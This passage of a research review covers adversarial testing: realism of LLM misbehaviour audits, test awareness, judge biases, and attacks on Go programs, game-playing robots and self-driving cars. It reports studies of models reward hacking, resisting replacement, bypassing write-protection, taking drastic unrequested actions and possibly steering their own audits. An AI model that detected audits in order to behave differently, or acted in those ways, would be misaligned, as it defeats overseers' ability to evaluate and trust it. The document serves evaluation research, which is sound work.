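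The library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. It did not significantly change how often the target, Sonnet 4.5, hacked. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

Recognising a test may still make a difference to this target. Even the improved audits lost about two comparisons out of three. As Kissane and colleagues note, a target might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in real use, and these audits may not have made it that certain.

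Realistic surroundings helped much less when the task itself looked suspicious. In another scenario, the target learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to stop the shutdown. With the library alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and also adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

### Lifelike prompts in unlifelike conversations

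Kissane and colleagues also tried to improve audits of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave the auditor a file of real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations, but even the auditor's opening prompts were barely more realistic as a result.

Language models that have seen many real user messages write more realistic prompts than ordinary chatbots do. Giving the auditor access to one raised the win rate of its opening prompts from 23% to 47%, but the full transcripts were no harder to tell from real ones.

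The judge's written reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still objected to the harmful subject matter and tidy storyline. Real people in a crisis rarely explain their situation in neat, escalating steps. The auditor had the same problem as the driving attackers whose individual actions looked normal but whose overall pattern did not.

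The judge's complaint about storylines is more useful than its complaint about harmful subjects for deciding what to fix. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, it also often cited the harmful subject but rarely mentioned the storyline.

### Order effects and inflated scores

Menon, a researcher in an AI safety mentoring programme, tested how much the win rate depends on presentation. Menon generated five audits about resisting shutdown and five about evading oversight and compared them with ten real conversations. Each pair appeared in both orders.

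Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 both found an audit more realistic when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet and 7 to 9 points for Opus. In one case, Sonnet wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but judged the same transcript to be genuine research work when it came second.

Menon recommends balancing the order of the transcripts, but this removes only part of the problem. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 40% of pairs regardless of content, and correctly identifies the audit in the rest. The audit then wins 40% of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first. Its balanced win rate is 20%, even though the judge identified the audit in every pair it judged by content. By the same calculation, Sonnet's order effect could add 15 to 21 points to a balanced win rate.

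Menon also had the judges score each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, so these scores imply a win rate of zero. In paired comparisons, the balanced win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet and 4% to 7% with Opus. Some of the gap may be because Menon averaged each score over three attempts, which reduces errors that remain in a single comparison. Menon leaves open whether single scores or paired comparisons better reflect the awareness that matters.

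These results make the size of Kissane and colleagues' improvement uncertain, but probably not its direction, since their other two measures also favoured the audits with real resources. But when Menon generated audits with the same kind of resources, Opus 4.5 never preferred one to a real conversation in 50 comparisons, even when the audit came second, the favoured position. So a win rate of 33% with one judge could be close to zero with a better one.

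### Improving every turn

The auditor in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the learned attackers discussed so far, because it searches for realistic actions. It does this through a process called critique refinement. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and a copy of the target picks whichever of the two versions looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions are compared in a knockout, and the winner is used in the audit.

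Their second method runs the target inside the real software that companies use to turn a language model into a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The auditor still invents the task, but the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are real.

The table gives the realism win rate for both methods, as judged by the target. The tests of the real coding software used only coding scenarios, so they have their own baseline.

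| Target | Ordinary audit | Critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | Real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped every target, although only the Sonnet and GPT-5.5 gains from the coding software were statistically significant. Combining critique refinement with the real software gave the highest win rate for every target in the coding scenarios. Still, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could nearly always spot the audit.

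The win rate depends on the judge as much as on the transcript. In an earlier version of the experiment, ordinary audits won 66% of comparisons when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was both target and judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, and 3% with Opus 4.7. Haiku usually rated the audits as more realistic than real conversations. Similarly, ScenGE's raters gave its attacks higher marks than other raters gave real driving.

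Audits were distinguishable from real sessions even when the tasks were ordinary. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. Both transcripts had the same task, so the judge must have been reacting to the simulated user and tool results.

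The win rate is weaker evidence of realism here, because copies of the target both choose the actions and judge the result. If the aim is only to stop the target from noticing the test, fooling that one model may be enough. The targets also voiced fewer suspicions according to two separate models, which is some independent evidence of realism.

Critique refinement also gives the target influence over its own test. A target could steer the auditor towards harmless scenarios in order to pass. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not study it in depth. Feedback can also weaken an audit unintentionally. GPT-5.5 considered the purpose of the audit in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In GPT-5.5's audits, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

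Making the audits more realistic also changed the kinds of misbehaviour they found. The refined audits were longer, less blatant and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with similar harm when it came as part of routine work. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach anyone. The refined audits rarely put it in that position, and its overall misbehaviour score fell. The situations had changed too, so these results do not show that either model behaved differently because it had stopped suspecting a test.

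The researchers also used a similar amount of computing power on longer audits with several attempts. The worst attempt from each audit contained more misbehaviour than critique refinement produced, but was much less realistic.

### Sensitivity to the auditor's materials

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found that giving auditors real resources can reduce the target's misbehaviour. The study gave auditors a real codebase and had three judge models score the target's reward hacking from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, scores were already so low that a fall would have been hard to detect.

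This seems to contradict Kissane and colleagues' study, so Slater and colleagues also ran that study's five scenarios with their library of resources. Hacking scores fell for three of the four pairs of auditor and target. When they graded the same transcripts with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, the results were in the same direction but no longer significant. The coarser yes-or-no scale may therefore have hidden an effect in the original study, although the two studies also used different models.

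Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in hacking. The target may hack less in realistic surroundings, or the codebase may limit the auditor to a scenario that is worse at provoking hacking. In the two pairs where hacking fell most, realism ratings rose by more than a point, which fits both explanations. To separate them, a researcher would have to keep the temptation to hack fixed and change only how realistic the surroundings are.

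By contrast, auditors that could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark produced much more hacking, with one average rising from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, which probably taught it how to set up an impossible task. In Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, which already describe such a task, the records made no difference according to Slater and colleagues' own judges.

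The three judges agreed fairly well about misbehaviour but hardly at all about realism, where agreement was at most 0.15 (1 is perfect). Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the ratings, which were mostly high. They may be right, but it also means the ratings could not distinguish audits within that range. Menon's judges, by contrast, gave audits low scores when they saw each one alone. Neither group checked its realism judges against people, so it is unclear whose scores were more accurate.

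### Continuing a real session

An auditor has less to invent if the conversation has already begun. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real coding session at a suitable point and let the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. The auditor steers the target towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. The judges score only what the target does after the cut.

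Lim and Neo measured realism on 90 of these audits, which came from 10 real sessions. They compared both the audits and the original sessions with 30 other real sessions. The audits had a win rate of 0.42 and the originals 0.43. Audits with the same temptations but no real opening scored 0.29.

The original sessions' score is a useful baseline because it shows how this judge scores real transcripts. But the audits share their openings with the originals, so much of the text the judge scored was genuine in both cases. Differences between the 10 sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' scores. A harder test would show the judge only the part after the cut, alongside the real session's continuation. The judge was also fairly lenient, since audits from scratch scored far higher here than most did with stronger judges.

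Keeping an audit realistic sometimes left the target untested. In several audits, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's password, and the auditor did not push it to. Targets used the password in only 1% to 6% of audits, depending on the model. When the task required changing a write-protected file, they tried to get round the protection in 87% to 94% of audits.

### Misbehaviour as a giveaway

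An audit tries to make the target misbehave, but misbehaviour is rare in real use, so a judge can spot many audits by looking for signs of it. Kissane and colleagues saw this when they compared real transcripts with each other. Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake conversations for tests if they contained harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

As a remedy, Lim and Neo included real misbehaviour in 10 of the 30 sessions in their comparison set. The other 20 were harmless. They write that an entirely harmless set could artificially increase the realism score, but such a set should lower the score, because any misbehaviour would reveal which session was the audit.

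A mixed set only partly solves the problem. Suppose that a judge always takes the transcript with misbehaviour for the test, and guesses if both or neither contain any. Perfectly realistic audits would then get these win rates:

| Real sessions in the comparison set | Audit with misbehaviour | Audit without misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 harmless | 0% | 50% |
| 20 harmless, 10 with misbehaviour | 17% | 67% |
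| 30 with misbehaviour | 50% | 100% |

With the mixed set, an audit scores much better if it fails to provoke misbehaviour, so an auditor that searched for a high win rate would have a reason not to provoke any. It would be fairer to compare audits that contain misbehaviour with only those real sessions that also contain it, just as a tester should compare simulated crashes with real ones. It is hard to find enough of these real sessions, particularly serious ones. Only four of Lim and Neo's ten were rated high in severity.

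Their own judge seems to have been less biased than the one in this example. Nearly all of the audits with the write-protected file contained misbehaviour, yet their win rate was within 0.01 of the original sessions'. But much of that misbehaviour was a routine-looking change to file permissions, and more serious harm might have stood out to the judge.

Targets can have the same bias in real use. Kissane and colleagues gave real harmful requests to two Claude models, and in about 1% of cases the models wrote that they might be in a test. An audit that arouses some suspicion may therefore still be representative, if the same request from a real user would arouse as much. Lim and Neo scanned both audits and real sessions for suspicion voiced by the target, and found possible cases in 5 of their 900 audits and 1 of 100 real sessions.

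## When a plausible attacker is worth having

Realism penalties and scores mostly favor attacks that resemble what people ordinarily do. That makes sense if the engineer is worried about accidents. But someone who wants a system to fail can behave as strangely as they like, and attackers trained without a realism term have exposed weaknesses that years of normal use did not.

### An opponent that never stands up

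*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots that play two-player games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Other researchers had trained these robots for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against versions of itself. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps and rewarded it only for winning. The attacker could move its own body but could not directly alter what the target saw.

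In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an attacker trained to play the blocker won 86%. The attacker stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner was reacting badly to seeing the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the attacker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical one, the runner won 99% of games against the same attacker. The same change made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%.

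Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to win. In sumo, where a fallen player loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. The kneeling attacker did well against one of three targets, but the other two lost to it less often than to normal opponents.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players place stones to surround territory, and capture stones they surround completely. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

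The first attacker left a few doomed stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early, as though it had already won. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in force, the doomed stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way.

A forum post, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, where players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Its author later called the situation less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was trained on variants of the computer rules and that they set it to play by those rules.

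They then stopped KataGo from passing early, which defeated the first attacker in all 1,000 games, and trained a second. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The ring attack also worked on the original KataGo:

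| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it must beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than through general skill. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although people had used KataGo since 2019.

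### Defences and new attackers

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo set to 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version set to 4,096 visits. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they trained the runner against the attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new attacker then won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it.

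Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Target's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked attack positions, network from December 2023 | 91% | 512 visits |
| The same defence, network from May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and target in turn | 81% | 512 visits |
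| The same defence, a different attacker | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| A vision transformer, a different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The attacker in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others all used variations on the ring. Human players find the differences between these variations subtle and can defend against all of them about equally well.

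The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

More recent work has made progress but has not solved the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network with both transformer layers and the older kind resists the ring attack better than one with only the older kind. The KataGo project announced in September 2026 that training was going well with its new transformer models, but results from Tseng and colleagues give reason to doubt that a new architecture is enough. Tseng and colleagues had also suggested training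 against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that methods of this kind helped in another two-player game, but a newly trained attacker still beat every agent more than half the time.

### Legal moves that nobody would play

Every move in these attacks was legal, so whether they were implausible depends on which of the six meanings we use. In the ring attack, KataGo loses through its own blunder, which an amateur could have avoided. The attack is implausible mainly in the sense that people don't normally play like that.

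A penalty for abnormal play could easily have hidden the weakness. Suppose the attack takes 100 moves, and a model of human play gives each move a tenth of the probability that the attacker gives it. The KL divergence is then 100 × log 10, or about 230. With a β of 0.1, the attacker would lose 23 points to the penalty and gain 1 point for winning. The attack would be worthwhile only with a β below about 0.004.

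The model of human play would also have gone out of date. After Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, other people used it to beat several leading Go programs. People's normal behaviour towards a system depends partly on what they know about its weaknesses, so recordings made before a weakness becomes public will underestimate how often people exploit it later.

In Go, even a very odd attack can prove that the target played badly. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and for such games there is a standard measure of weakness:

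$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\alpha}\, U(\alpha, \pi) - v$$

U(α, π) is the average result of attacker α against target π, and v is the result the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. If U(α, π) is above v, the target must have made mistakes. A perfect Go player that took each colour half the time would win at least half its games against anyone, so KataGo could only have lost 97% of its games through its own errors.

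Driving offers no such guarantee, because a hostile driver can ram even a perfect driver. If U counts crashes, v is close to its maximum, and a crash alone doesn't show how well the target drove. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for a similar reason, noting that even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. Testers of self-driving cars therefore need a further condition, such as avoidability, that Go meets automatically.

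### Failures that nobody can use

Some attacks require powers that no opponent has, so an engineer has little reason to defend against them. Wang and colleagues criticise another group's attack on KataGo, which added two moves to the board and made it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They point out that an attacker able to dictate its opponent's moves could simply make the opponent resign.

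Even a failure that could happen on a real road is hard to act on without knowing its cause. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) observes that two scenes can end in the same collision but expose different weaknesses. The car may have recognised a hazard too late in one and attended to irrelevant parts of the road in the other. This suggests that odd attacks can also be useful, because if a bizarre manoeuvre reveals that a car recognises hazards too late, engineers can look for an ordinary scene in which the same fault causes a crash.

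Odd attacks are not always stronger. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that disguising a harmful request with obscure text almost never worked against these models, while attacks that adapted to the target worked more often.

### What training on extreme attacks does

Extreme attacks also make poor training data, which is another argument for restraint. The runner that Gleave and colleagues trained only against their attacker lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Mixing in normal opponents helped, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining. KataGo's developer kept the share of attack positions in the training data small, partly to protect the program's play in ordinary games.

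For driving, Mei and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. Their method, described earlier, retrains an attacker to keep its attacks avoidable. They used CAT as the unrestricted attacker, trained drivers on 382 recorded scenes, and tested them on 98 others. Values after ± show the spread between training runs.

| Training scenes | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completed, under attack |
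|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% |
| CAT's attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% |
| Avoidable attacks | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% |
| Avoidable attacks, matched to the driver | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% |

Keeping the attacks avoidable helped on every measure, but in normal traffic the gain over CAT was only about one fewer crash per 98 scenes, well within the spread between runs. The 2.5-percentage-point gain under attack is somewhat more convincing.

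The driver trained on CAT's attacks crashed less and completed more of its route than the one trained on recorded traffic, so the results do not show unrestricted attacks making the driver timid. This may be because CAT's attacks are not very extreme. CAT chooses among paths that a traffic model predicts, and when Mei and colleagues checked about 15,000 such paths, their expert failed to cope with only 606, or 4%. Retraining cut that number to 20. CAT picks the most dangerous path in each scene, so probably more than 4% of the attacks it uses are unavoidable.

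In one of FREA's test towns, training against the unconstrained attacker made a driver crash more often in ordinary traffic, which is stronger evidence of harm. The training gains from ScenePilot and SAGE also favour constraining the attacker. But Mei and colleagues' comparison, like FREA's, mainly tests whether the target can escape, so it supports keeping training attacks avoidable more than making them lifelike.

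The last row of the table adds what Mei and colleagues call learnability guidance. A neural network predicts the driver's current chance p of getting through each scene, based partly on how the driver acts in 149 standard situations. Training then chooses scenes in proportion to 1 − p. Unlike Rutherford and colleagues' p(1 − p), this rule gives impossible scenes the highest weight, so the method depends on removing them first.

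With this guidance, the driver needed 40.6% fewer training steps than with CAT to bring its crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. The figure is fragile because the driver trained on CAT's attacks barely reached that threshold, finishing at 15.95%. With a slightly higher threshold, the saving might have been much smaller.

Training only on plausible attacks can leave other weaknesses open. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a chatbot trained mainly to resist prompts that a person could read. The training reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable prompts from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. It also reduced the success rate of GCG, which typically adds a string of nonsense to the prompt, but only from 61.6% to 25.3%. GCG uses the target's internal calculations and the other two methods do not, which may explain part of the difference.

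### Whose behaviour should the attacker imitate?

Much of this disagreement goes away if the plausibility term describes the person the attacker stands for. A careless driver, an ordinary user and a determined enemy have different habits and different limits:

| Person | What should limit the attacker | How to weigh a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Careless driver | A model of real driving, mistakes included | By how often it would happen and how bad it would be |
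| Ordinary user | A model of what users write in that setting | By how many users would run into it |
| Determined enemy | The enemy's access, knowledge, money and willingness to take risks | By the damage, even if only one attack works |

The KL penalty can represent some of these differences. In the formula for the best attacker, a very large β describes somebody who behaves as usual whatever happens to the target, while a β near zero describes somebody who cares only about making the target fail. But an enemy may also do things to which an ordinary reference model assigns almost no probability, so limits on access and resources describe an enemy better than a penalty for unusual behavior does. OpenAI's GPT-Red already does part of this by limiting what the attacker may alter.

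How often ordinary people do something is also a poor guide to how often an enemy will do it, because an enemy who finds a weakness will repeat whatever works. Crash-rate estimation weights each attack by its frequency in normal traffic, which suits accidents but not deliberate attacks.

Attackers also respond to defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests protections against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It searches for new attacks against each defence and counts one success as proof that the defence can fail. The strongest defences it tested restricted where the agent could get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The Go results also suggest that resisting known attacks is not enough, since KataGo learned to resist each known version of the ring attack and then lost to the next.

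### One pedestrian, two explanations

Suppose a self-driving car has stopped at a crosswalk. A pedestrian steps into the road, steps back, and steps out again as soon as the car starts to move. The pedestrian does this ten times in a row, and the car doesn't get past the crosswalk.

A careless pedestrian might step in front of a driverless car once by accident. If the chance is one in 20 each time and the occasions are independent, the chance of doing so ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion. A prankster who has learned that driverless cars always stop will do it on purpose. If the prankster carries on after each success with probability 0.9, the chance of reaching ten is about 0.39.

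Now let an attacker earn 1 point for blocking the car ten times, with a KL penalty and a β of 0.1. The choice of reference model decides whether the test ever includes this attack:

| Reference model | Probability of ten blocks in a row | How often the best attacker does it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless pedestrians | 10⁻¹³ | About once in 460 million episodes |
| Pranksters | 0.39 | More than 99.9% of episodes |
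| All pedestrians, of whom one in 100,000 is a prankster | 0.000004 | About 8% of episodes |

With these made-up numbers, nearly everyone who blocks a car ten times is a prankster, even though pranksters are very rare. Waiting is sensible if the pedestrian is confused, but a prankster wants the car to wait, so the car might do better to call a remote operator when facing a prankster.

Other attacks are plausible only if the person is being careless. Someone looking at a phone may step out two metres in front of a moving car, but a prankster who wants to stop the car without getting hurt would not. An attacker that represents pranksters should therefore lose reward for risking injury, while one that represents distracted pedestrians should not, because they haven't noticed the risk.
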